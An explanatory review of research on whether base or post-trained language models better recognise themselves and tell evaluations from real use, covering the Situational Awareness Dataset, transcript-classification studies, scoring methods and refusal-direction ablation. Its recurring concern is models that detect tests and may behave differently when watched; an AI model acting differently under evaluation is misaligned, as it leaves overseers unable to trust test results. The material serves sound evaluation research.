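# Post-training and pretraining scale as sources of situational awareness in language models

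## What are base models, post-trained models and situational awareness tests?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests, which companies sell as a "chat" or "instruct" model. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. This includes knowing that it is a language model, who made it, and whether a text comes from a test or a customer. Safety researchers measure situational awareness largely because a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two, which would make good test results weak evidence about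 real use.

Scores on these tests depend on both the size of the pretrained network and the training that follows. Separating the two effects requires knowing what each phase of training does.

### Pretraining

The objective of pretraining fits on one line. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the developers adjust the network's parameters to make this sum small:

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

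Each term in the training loss is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. The loss treats all tokens alike and does not distinguish speakers from listeners, so a base model by default continues documents rather than answering anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

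A base model can have learned who made it and still answer "Who made you?" incorrectly. The most likely continuation depends on the kind of document the question appears in, perhaps an interview or a story about a robot. Because pretraining doesn't establish whom "you" refers to, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

In recent models the line between pretraining and post-training has blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base training had three stages. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data aimed at code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens to lengthen the texts they can handle. The team released a checkpoint from the end of every stage, so other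 researchers can test each one separately. The midtraining data included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training, so an Olmo 3 base model has already trained on material that resembles an assistant's work. Anyone who uses such a model as a baseline untouched by instruction data will probably underestimate the effect of that data.

### Post-training

Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. The table lists them in their usual order and shows how much data each used in two recipes he considers canonical, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and the open recipe Tülu 3 (2024).

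| Stage | Data | What the training favours | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Requests with example answers | The tokens of the example answer | About 10,000 examples | About 1 million examples |
| Preference training | Rival answers to one request, with a judgement of which is better | Answers like the preferred ones | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for reinforcement learning | About 1 million pairs |
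| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Problems whose answers a program can check | Answers that pass the check | None | About 10,000 prompts |

Instruction tuning keeps the loss of pretraining and changes what goes into it. Developers write each conversation in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. Then they usually mask out everything except the assistant's words:

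loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where mₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others

Some developers train on every assistant turn in a conversation, others only on the last one. Either way, the network is not trained to predict what users write. This matters for test detection (telling evaluation from real use) because most of the evidence is in the user's turn. If a post-trained model can recognise a typical exam question or a hurried customer's request, much of that ability probably comes from pretraining. Post-training can still change which features of a request influence the answer, because the assistant's tokens depend on the user's words even when those words are masked from the loss.

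Preference training compares whole answers, whereas instruction tuning trains the model to predict a single given answer token by token. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model r, usually starting from the instruction-tuned model. They fit it so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant towards high scores, commonly with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods favour the answers judges prefer, so correctness matters only as far as the judges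 notice it. Preference training could therefore make a model sound more confident or more modest about itself without making it more accurate.

In the last stage, a program replaces the judge and, for example, checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Developers sample several answers to each problem, take gradient steps towards the correct ones and repeat this on the same problems, sometimes for hundreds of passes. These problems contain no information about who made the model or where it is running, so any change in situational awareness at this stage would have to be a side effect.

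Some developers use a different order. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, began post-training its reasoning model R1 with a modest set of worked solutions, moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, returned to instruction tuning on about 800,000 samples and finished with a mixture of checkable rewards and preferences. Lambert calculates that R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and reports that the scale of post-training has grown dramatically since. A finding about post-training from a 2023 chat model may therefore not apply to a 2026 model.

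The content of post-training data can matter as well as its quantity. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier model family from the institute that made Olmo 3, reports a small example. While preparing instruction data for the 1-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the team noticed that synthetic examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with answers that gave invented cutoff dates or opened with "As an AI language model...", so they removed those examples. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that instruction data can teach a model to talk about itself without giving it accurate information about itself.

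### Scale

Scale here means parameter count unless the text says otherwise, because that is the figure most easily available for open models. It is only a rough guide to how much a model had the chance to learn, since models also differ in how many tokens they trained on. In Lambert's survey of recent models, Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters (32 billion of them active for any one token) and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, while Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and trained on 25 trillion. Training data can also differ between models with the same parameter count. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model at roughly a sixth of the tokens used for Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

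Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens could differ widely in how much text about language models they were trained on. A corpus that ends in 2021 contains no ChatGPT transcripts and very little discussion of how laboratories test chatbots, while one that ends in 2025 has plenty of both. Newer model families tend to have both later corpora and newer post-training, so a comparison across families reflects these differences as well as size.

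### Situational awareness and its parts

Psychologists applied the term "situational awareness" to pilots and other operators before anyone applied it to language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines an AI's situational awareness as its ability "to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances". Following Laine et al. (2024), it divides this ability into self-knowledge, inferences about the situation, and actions that fit both. The definition makes no claim about experience. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) explicitly uses "awareness" to mean a measurable functional capacity and leaves consciousness aside.

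Self-knowledge is correct information that a model has about its own identity, abilities, states or behaviour. "How many parameters do you have?" tests this knowledge. Self-location is working out where one is, for example in a test or in real use, and what the date is. Li and colleagues use "contextual self-localization" for a closely related ability, telling training, evaluation and deployment apart. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which draws on a set of 203 short entries, includes the item "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with yes and no as the options. This item is weak because its wording gives the answer away. A more demanding version shows the model a prompt and asks whether it comes from a test or from an ordinary user.

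Developers can put facts about a model's identity, such as who made it, into the post-training data, and the model can memorise them because they are the same in every conversation. Self-location includes knowing whether the current conversation is a test, which varies between conversations, so the model has to infer it from the text at hand. Post-training can at most teach the model better ways to make that inference.

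Other writers divide situational awareness differently. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out five progressive levels: recognising that one is an AI, recognising the context, understanding one's training, reasoning about the consequences of one's outputs, and predicting one's own behaviour. Calling the levels progressive implies an empirical claim that the abilities emerge in that order. Li and colleagues reserve "situational awareness" for awareness of the outside environment and treat self-knowledge as a separate kind of awareness. The broader definition is better suited to comparing base and post-trained models because the best-known benchmark uses it and because it leaves open whether the component abilities increase and decrease together.

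### The Situational Awareness Dataset

That benchmark is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It made the comparison between base and chat models prominent. According to the teaching slides *The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in 16 tasks, and its makers ran it on 16 models. The tasks fall into seven categories:

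- Self-knowledge: facts, influence and introspection.
- Inferences: stages (where in a model's life a text belongs) and self-recognition.
- Actions: ID-leverage (acting on knowledge of one's own identity) and anti-imitation (producing what plain imitation of the training text would not).

This sorting is open to dispute, since Li and colleagues place self-recognition under self-knowledge. Questions are multiple-choice or free-form. Each answer earns full credit or none, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the seven category scores.

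Later studies have reused a set of 400 questions from the stages category. Half are built on real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT and half on items from published benchmarks, and the model has to say which kind each one is. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) use these questions in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of open models that includes base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.

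Laine and colleagues reported that chat models generally scored higher than their base models, and that scores generally rose when the prompt reminded the model that it is a language model. The second result makes the first harder to interpret. If a reminder helps, the score depends partly on whether the model treats the question as being about itself, and a chat model trained on thousands of first-person exchanges is more likely to do that without a reminder.

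Uuk and colleagues, who graded the evidence from studies available up to August 2025, are sceptical of SAD for another reason. Its scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, so they may measure general ability as much as anything specific to situational awareness. They add that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, in which case the stages questions would partly test what the corpus contained. The correlation is a more serious problem when comparing large and small models than when comparing a base model with its own chat version, because a base model and its chat version share their pretraining and much of their general knowledge. But the chat version also has an advantage that has little to do with self-knowledge, because it has learned to respond to questions with answers in the form requested. An average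 over seven categories can also rise while the score in one of them falls, so a "generally higher" result doesn't rule out tasks on which post-training has no effect or lowers performance.

### What could a higher score mean?

When a post-trained model scores higher than its base model, post-training may have supplied new facts, made something the model already had easier to express, or created a new ability.

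A base model cannot have learned facts that did not exist until after pretraining. For example, if a company picks its assistant's name after pretraining has ended, the name has to come from post-training data or from the system's instructions.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a strong form of the idea that post-training mostly changes expression. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert accepts a milder version that he calls elicitation. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its makers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. He rejects the strong form because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write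 long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. He thinks elicitation describes light post-training well, but is a less accurate description of the compute-heavy post-training at frontier laboratories.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows how to test for changes in expression by comparing a model's answers with the output of probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from the model's internal activations. For statements with and without negation, probes distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. Probes could also detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, but post-training made the models' answers to that question worse on average. Post-training can therefore improve expression, but it does not always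 do so.

A new ability is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers would have to show that it appears on questions whose answers were not in the post-training data, and that they cannot find it in the base model with either a probe or a well-chosen prompt. Even if they don't find it, the base model may still have the ability, because they may have used the wrong probe or prompt.

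## How can the effect of post-training be separated from the effect of size?

Suppose a chat model with 70 billion parameters scores 15 points higher on a situational awareness test than a base model with 7 billion. The models differ in both size and post-training, so either could account for all 15 points. Size could also have added 20 points and post-training subtracted 5. Comparing more such pairs would not separate the two effects, because size and post-training would change together in every pair. Researchers have to hold one constant while varying the other, and there are three usual ways to do this.

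### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a base model and the post-trained model its developer made from it. Both have the same parameter count and pretraining, so a difference in score must come from post-training or from how testers prompted them. Prompting is a serious alternative explanation because testers usually give the base model a text to continue and the post-trained model a chat message.

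Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared base models with their post-trained versions by asking for the areas of 100 places. They tested the base models by completion and the post-trained models by both chat and completion. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, got 88 per cent right. The post-trained version got 59 per cent by chat and 58 per cent by completion, so the loss came from changes to the weights rather than the chat format. The post-trained version of Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size and a generation older, scored only 8 points below its base version. A matched pair therefore measures the effect of one developer's recipe at one size, and another recipe may have a quite different effect.

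### Checkpoint series

A matched pair also shows only the combined effect of all post-training stages. Checkpoints from every stage, like those the Olmo developers publish, let researchers see which stages change the score. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured test detection in four Olmo 3 checkpoints at 7 and 32 billion parameters: base, instruction-tuned, DPO and a reasoning version.

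A series of this kind shows when a score changed, but not why. DPO always follows instruction tuning in the Olmo recipe, so a rise at the DPO checkpoint might depend on the instruction tuning before it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses this by branching off from the official series. It applies DPO directly to the base checkpoint, and it also retrains the instruction-tuned checkpoint on the preferred answers alone. These branches are closer to a proper experiment, but they require GPU time and still cover only one model family.

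### Size series

A size series varies parameter count while holding post-training fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* covers 15 instruction-tuned models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The study used instruction-tuned models partly because they come with standard chat templates, and it left out a fifth family, Qwen, because its results looked anomalous. Post-training still varies across the 15 models because each family's developers used different data and different amounts of it, so a trend within one family is easier to interpret than a trend across all of them.

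Researchers can separate the two effects better by post-training the models themselves. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes four base models that were instruction-tuned on the same 70,000 examples. The models ranked in the same order on a software engineering benchmark before and after tuning. Four models would keep their order by chance once in 24 times, and the paper treats the result as a consistency check. By contrast, *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, says that the ranking of models by base score does not hold after post-training. The model's developers therefore judged each checkpoint by briefly fine-tuning it, and they found continued gains where the base scores seemed to have stalled.

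A shared post-training recipe would also suit tests of situational awareness, but it would have to resemble real post-training. A light recipe with no examples of an assistant talking about itself could fail to reproduce post-training's effect on situational awareness.

### A model with an interaction

The most informative data set crosses the designs, with base and post-trained versions at several sizes. A simple regression then describes the scores:

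S = a + b·log₁₀(N) + c·P + d·P·log₁₀(N)

S is the score, N is the number of parameters, and P is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. A tenfold increase in size raises the score by b among base models and by b + d among post-trained models. Post-training adds c + d·log₁₀(N) to the score, so its effect depends on size unless d, called the interaction, is zero.

Take a constructed example with a small model of 1 billion parameters and a large one of 10 billion.

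| | Base | Post-trained | Added by post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Large | 53 | 65 | 12 |
| Added by size | 3 | 13 | |

The score rises by 15 points from the small base model to the large chat model. Enlarging the model first adds 3 points, and post-training it afterwards adds 12. Post-training first adds 2 points, and enlarging the model afterwards adds 13. Both breakdowns are correct, and they differ because of the interaction, 12 − 2 = 10 points, which appears only when the model is both large and post-trained. Dividing the interaction equally gives 8 points to size and 7 to post-training, but this is a convention, and no single split of the 15 points is the correct one.

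With N counted in billions, the coefficients are a = 50, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 10. With N counted in single parameters, c becomes −88, because it is now the effect of post-training on a model with one parameter. The predictions are the same either way, so a large negative c in a regression table may reflect the units of N and does not by itself show that post-training does harm.

In this example, a series of only chat models would show a slope of 13 points per tenfold increase in size, and a series of only base models would show a slope of 3. Both slopes are correct, but a finding that "awareness grows with size" in chat models can't be generalized to base models.

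Sampling error affects the interaction most because the interaction combines four scores. On a test of 400 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the four errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 5 points, so even a 10-point interaction would be only just distinguishable from zero. An equation with four coefficients also fits any four scores perfectly, so researchers need more sizes to test whether a straight line in log₁₀(N) fits. If they pool several model families, they also need a separate a for each.

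Post-training can also improve performance on one task and reduce it on another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two small grammar tasks. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", with an advantage on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved arithmetic, and only they eventually learned when to use "is". Averaging the two tasks would have hidden both results, which is a reason to fit the regression separately for each task in a situational awareness benchmark.

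### How many parameters is post-training worth?

If the interaction is zero, the gain from post-training converts neatly into size. Let N′ be the size at which a base model would match a post-trained model of size N. Setting the two predictions equal gives:

a + b·log₁₀(N′) = a + b·log₁₀(N) + c

log₁₀(N′/N) = c/b

N′/N = 10^(c/b)

If a tenfold increase in size adds 3 points on a test, a recipe that adds 6 points raises the score as much as a hundredfold (10²) increase in parameters. Nayan and colleagues report a slope of about 0.07 per tenfold increase for one measure of test detection, and gains of 0.05 to 0.17 from instruction tuning. By the same formula, the smallest and largest gains are equivalent to increasing size by factors of roughly 5 and 270. Both factors are rough because the slope came from pooling base and post-trained models, so it is not quite b.

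*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses a similar conversion. It expresses the benefit of a post-training enhancement as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to grow to reach the same performance without the enhancement. The paper often reports only a lower bound. If an enhanced model outperforms a bigger model that lacks the enhancement, the gain is at least the ratio of the bigger model's training compute to the smaller model's. The same method works for parameter counts and doesn't require fitting a line.

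With an interaction between size and post-training, the exponent becomes (c + d·log₁₀(N))/b, so the parameter equivalent of post-training depends on the size of the starting model. In the constructed example, post-training has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by about 5 for the small model and 10,000 for the large one. The second figure implies a base model with 100 trillion parameters, far outside the range of the data. The ratio also becomes very large when b is close to zero, so a huge parameter equivalent on a task where size hardly matters may reflect only the small value of b.

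### Why base models are hard to test

A base model's score often doesn't mean the same thing as a post-trained model's score, though all of this assumes it does. The first obstacle is the chat format. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a base checkpoint in which the vectors representing two chat markers are exactly zero, because the developers trained them only during post-training. Wrapping a question in those markers gives the network no usable signal about who is speaking. The wrong format can also greatly lower a score. In the same paper, one hybrid model, tested on 20 instruction-following prompts, scored 17.9 with a template that left 12 of its answers looping and 60.8 with another that left only one looping.

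Without a chat format, a base model may follow "Is this conversation a test?" with another question or a list of options. The standard remedy is to include solved examples in the prompt. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark for base models, mostly uses three examples because base models often struggle with instructions and format constraints.

In situational awareness tests, an example about the model's identity may give away the answer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a good solution, though for a different kind of test. It put six worked records before every question, showing three mechanical rules that the test didn't use, each satisfied once and not satisfied once. A model could learn the format from these records without learning anything about the test's content or picking up a preference for one answer. The paper tested post-trained models both with the same records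 and by chat, to measure the effect of the format separately.

The remaining difficulty is that base models can be biased towards answering "yes". A question about whether the model notices something unusual invites an interesting answer when it is written as a script with "User:" and "Assistant:". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an intervention in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had taken place.

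### Answer probabilities or generated text

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by not asking the base model to write anything. They take each possible answer and calculate how probable the network finds it as a continuation of the question:

score of answer i = Σⱼ log p(token j of answer i | question, earlier tokens of answer i)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the sum of log probabilities, which favours short answers, so testers often divide the sum by the number of characters. They can also subtract the answer's log probability without the question, to remove the advantage of common phrases. The cloze format leaves the alternatives out of the prompt, while the multiple-choice format lists them with letters, and testers compare the probabilities of the letters.

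The choice between these formats can determine the result. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian base models of 2 billion parameters with two defensible setups. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be a complete reversal). They could test only their small Norwegian and Finnish models in both formats, and the cloze format was more informative for those models. The lettered format became competitive only in models of 7 billion parameters or more. A size series that uses letters throughout will therefore partly measure how models learn to handle letters.

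Hu and Frank (2024) describe the general form of this problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrow the idea of "task demands" from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because the question is confusing. In one of their comparisons, they measured the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage, then asked the model in words which word was most likely to come next. Models scored lower with the second method, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training. A demanding format therefore makes the effect of size look larger. It very likely inflates the effect of post-training too, because post-training mostly trains models to follow instructions.

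Answer probabilities, by contrast, can be misleading for post-trained models. Such a model may open with a polite phrase or a refusal, so the most probable letter at the first position may not be the letter it goes on to choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the text answers of instruction-tuned models, especially where a refusal is likely. One would expect refusals and disclaimers on questions about a model's own nature. *Look at the Text* (2024) finds that instruction-tuned models generally score better on MMLU, an academic exam, when graded on their text answers rather than on first-token probabilities.

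Scaling the option probabilities so that they add up to 1 can conceal the mismatch. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, illustrate their scoring with a yes-or-no question for which a model gives "A" a probability of 1 per cent and "B" 3 per cent. Scaling turns these into 25 and 75 per cent, even though the model gave 96 per cent of its probability to outputs other than "A" or "B". The researchers also average over different orders of the options, because models tend to favour options in particular positions. With this scoring, they found little overall difference between base and instruction-tuned versions on questions about population statistics, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

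No scoring method is neutral between base and post-trained models. The best available practice is probably to score the base model by answer probabilities, score the post-trained model by both answer probabilities and generated answers, and distrust any difference between the models that appears under only one of the two methods.

### Hit rates, discrimination and AUROC

A raw hit rate is the share of real cases a model detects. It is worthless alone, because a model that always answers "yes" has a perfect one. Discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate:

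discrimination = P("yes" | present) − P("yes" | absent)

A model that always says "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that always says "no" also scores 0. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter variant for models asked to report a planted concept, counting a hit only when the model also identifies the concept.

Discrimination still depends on a model's threshold for answering "yes", but AUROC does not. AUROC is calculated from a graded score, such as the probability of "yes", and equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for every test prompt and 0.90 for every real one. If testers take the more probable answer, it is always "yes", so discrimination is 0. AUROC is a perfect 1 because every test prompt scores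 higher than every real one. Post-training could move the threshold to 0.92 and raise discrimination to 1 without adding any information.

When only yes-or-no answers are available, AUROC equals (1 + discrimination)/2, so the two measures are interchangeable. Nayan and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because accuracy depends on the threshold and one of their data sets had unequal numbers of the two classes. On that data set, the post-trained Gemma 3 1B ranked the prompts better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.622, but classified only 41.7 per cent of them correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

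A high AUROC shows that the information reaches the model's output probabilities. Safety also depends on what a model does by default, and discrimination is the more relevant measure of that. If a base model and its post-trained version have the same AUROC but different discrimination, both have the signal but use it differently.

### Trained denials

Post-training can also push the dividing line too far towards "no". Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, and an assistant trained this way may also deny noticing something it has registered. Its score then falls although its ability has stayed the same or improved.

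*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this directly. The experimenters added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. They then removed the direction associated with refusing requests from the activations of the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. Detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent, so the gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 points. Four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The learned reluctance was suppressing many correct detections as well as false alarms.

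A prompt can sometimes overcome a model's reluctance to report its internal states without changing the weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a post-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters during one turn of a conversation and asked about the injection in the next. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one, a difference too small to notice by reading sampled answers. When the experimenters added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The signal was strong in layers near the end of the network and faded in the last two or three. The team tested no base model, so trained denial is only one possible cause of the fading. The document doesn't help every model,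 since it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

### What a prompt can supply

The forerunner of the Situational Awareness Dataset had already shown this sensitivity to prompts. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (Laine, Meinke and Evans, 2023) presented a workshop benchmark with questions about how a model can and cannot influence the world, and about whether a text was likely to come from pretraining, instruction tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model in the prompt that it was a language model raised scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points, but had mixed effects on the questions about where a text came from.

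The difference between the two parts makes sense, because someone who knows that "you" refers to a language model can work out that "you" cannot pick up a parcel, but this knowledge is little help in deciding whether a paragraph came from a benchmark or a customer. Comparing models without the reminder may overstate the effect of post-training by including gains that the reminder alone could produce. Suppose a base model scores 50 without the reminder and 60 with it, while its post-trained version scores 62 either way. Post-training then adds 12 points without the reminder and 2 with it.

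## Do post-trained models tell tests from real use better than base models?

When someone asks directly whether a conversation is a test, post-trained models usually answer better than their base models. Much of the advantage seems to come from recognising what benchmark questions look like. The main evidence comes from Nayan and colleagues, who had 37 open models classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or real use. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

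### The transcript task

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task. A model reads a finished conversation and answers a question such as "Was the above conversation an evaluation?" *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, describes the original collection as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the whole collection and 0.95 on its agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human score of about 0.92 on the whole collection.

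Nayan and colleagues used only chat conversations, which are harder to classify. Human annotators scored 0.819, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.789 and GPT-4.1 0.760. The best open model, Qwen 3 14B, scored 0.714. Of the 37 models, 24 did significantly better than chance. About two would have done so by luck if none of them could tell tests from real use. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance.

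Instruction tuning raised AUROC by at least 0.05, with the largest gains in Gemma 2 9B (0.17) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.15). A tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07. Turning on reasoning mode did not reliably help the Qwen 3 models, changing their AUROC by less than 0.015.

A model with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 can still mistake most real conversations for tests. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.676 and labelled 78.7 per cent of the tests as evaluations, but it also labelled 67.1 per cent of the real conversations as evaluations. The same model scored 0.644 in the main comparison, so a gap of 0.03 between two models may mean very little.

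Sampling error is another reason to be cautious about small gains. If the 500 transcripts were split evenly, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.026. A gain of 0.17 is far larger than that, but a gain of 0.05 in a single pair could be partly noise. Nayan and colleagues also warn against reading much into the order of the top few models, whose confidence intervals overlap.

### What the gain is worth in parameters

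At 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters, the smallest gain from instruction tuning matches the effect of making a model 10^(0.05/0.07) ≈ 5 times larger, and the largest gain matches the effect of making it 10^(0.17/0.07) ≈ 270 times larger. At that upper figure, a base version of Gemma 2 would need about 2.4 trillion parameters to match the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest model in the study is 64 times the size of the smallest, or 1.8 tenfold increases, which would add about 0.13. The effect of size across the entire range is therefore smaller than the largest gain from instruction tuning and larger than the smallest. Nayan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than scale. Their numbers support this for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not for every family.

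The pooled slope of 0.07 also hides a difference between base and post-trained models. Subtracting the reported gains from the instruction-tuned models' scores gives about 0.51 for base Gemma 2 9B and about 0.49 for base Llama 3.1 8B, both at chance. Since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models were also near chance, base Gemma 2 models apparently gained almost nothing between 2 and 9 billion parameters, while the instruction-tuned ones rose to 0.676. Scores therefore improved only when a model was both larger and instruction-tuned.

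With an interaction this strong, the multiplier of 270 has little meaning. If the slope among base models were 0.03, the same gain of 0.17 would correspond to a factor of about 460,000. It is safer to conclude that base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters failed at this task in the form they received it, while their instruction-tuned versions had some success.

The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. Qwen 3, the strongest family, appears only in post-trained form, so the study doesn't show how much of its score comes from pretraining. Each Qwen 3 model also counts twice, with reasoning on and with it off, although the weights are the same. Phi-4 has no base and instruction-tuned versions at the same size. Matched pairs therefore come from only five of the seven families.

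The wording of the question may also favour post-trained models. Needham and colleagues chose their five questions from a pool of 28 by how well and how cheaply they worked with GPT-4.1, a post-trained model. *EvalDetectBench* chose questions separately for each model, which raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over the original five, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds among the open models. A fair comparison of a base model with its post-trained version would use the best questions for each, and this might well shrink the gain from instruction tuning.

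### Separating format from context

Real users seldom send multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, and benchmarks consist largely of such things. A model could therefore do well on the transcript task by recognising the format of a benchmark, without using any other evidence about where a conversation came from. Devbunova built a set of prompts to separate the two, and Nayan and colleagues ran 32 of their models on 5,733 of these prompts. The set crosses format with context:

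| | From a test | From a real user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | Users' requests to ChatGPT, rewritten by another model as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, MuTual | Users' requests to ChatGPT as they wrote them |

Devbunova also matched the lengths of the ordinary benchmark questions and the unaltered user requests, because the benchmark questions were originally about twice as long.

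It is easy to work out how a model that looked only at format would do. Let p be the share of tests in benchmark format and q the share of real prompts in that format. In a comparison of one test with one real prompt, the model wins when only the test looks like a benchmark, and it ties when they look alike:

AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

A model that recognizes only benchmark format scores 0.5 when that format is equally common among tests and real prompts. In ordinary collections the format is much more common among tests, so the same model appears to tell tests from real use. A gap of 35 percentage points would be enough to match the 0.676 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct on the chat transcripts, and a gap of 43 points would match the 0.714 of Qwen 3 14B.

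On the crossed prompts, most of the ability disappeared:

| Model | AUROC on chat transcripts | AUROC on crossed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning off | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Gemma 2 9B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified more than 90 per cent of the benchmark-format tests correctly but almost none of the real requests in benchmark format, so they were sorting prompts by format. Gemma 3 1B Instruct had the best score on the crossed prompts, at only 0.622, although models in its size range did no better than chance on the transcripts.

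Nayan and colleagues report scores on the crossed prompts for four base models, ranging from 0.498 to 0.530. The seven post-trained runs they report range from 0.329 to 0.622 and average 0.50. The base and post-trained models are not matched pairs, so this comparison can't establish how post-training affects this version of the task. But it shows no sign of the advantage that post-trained models had on the transcripts.

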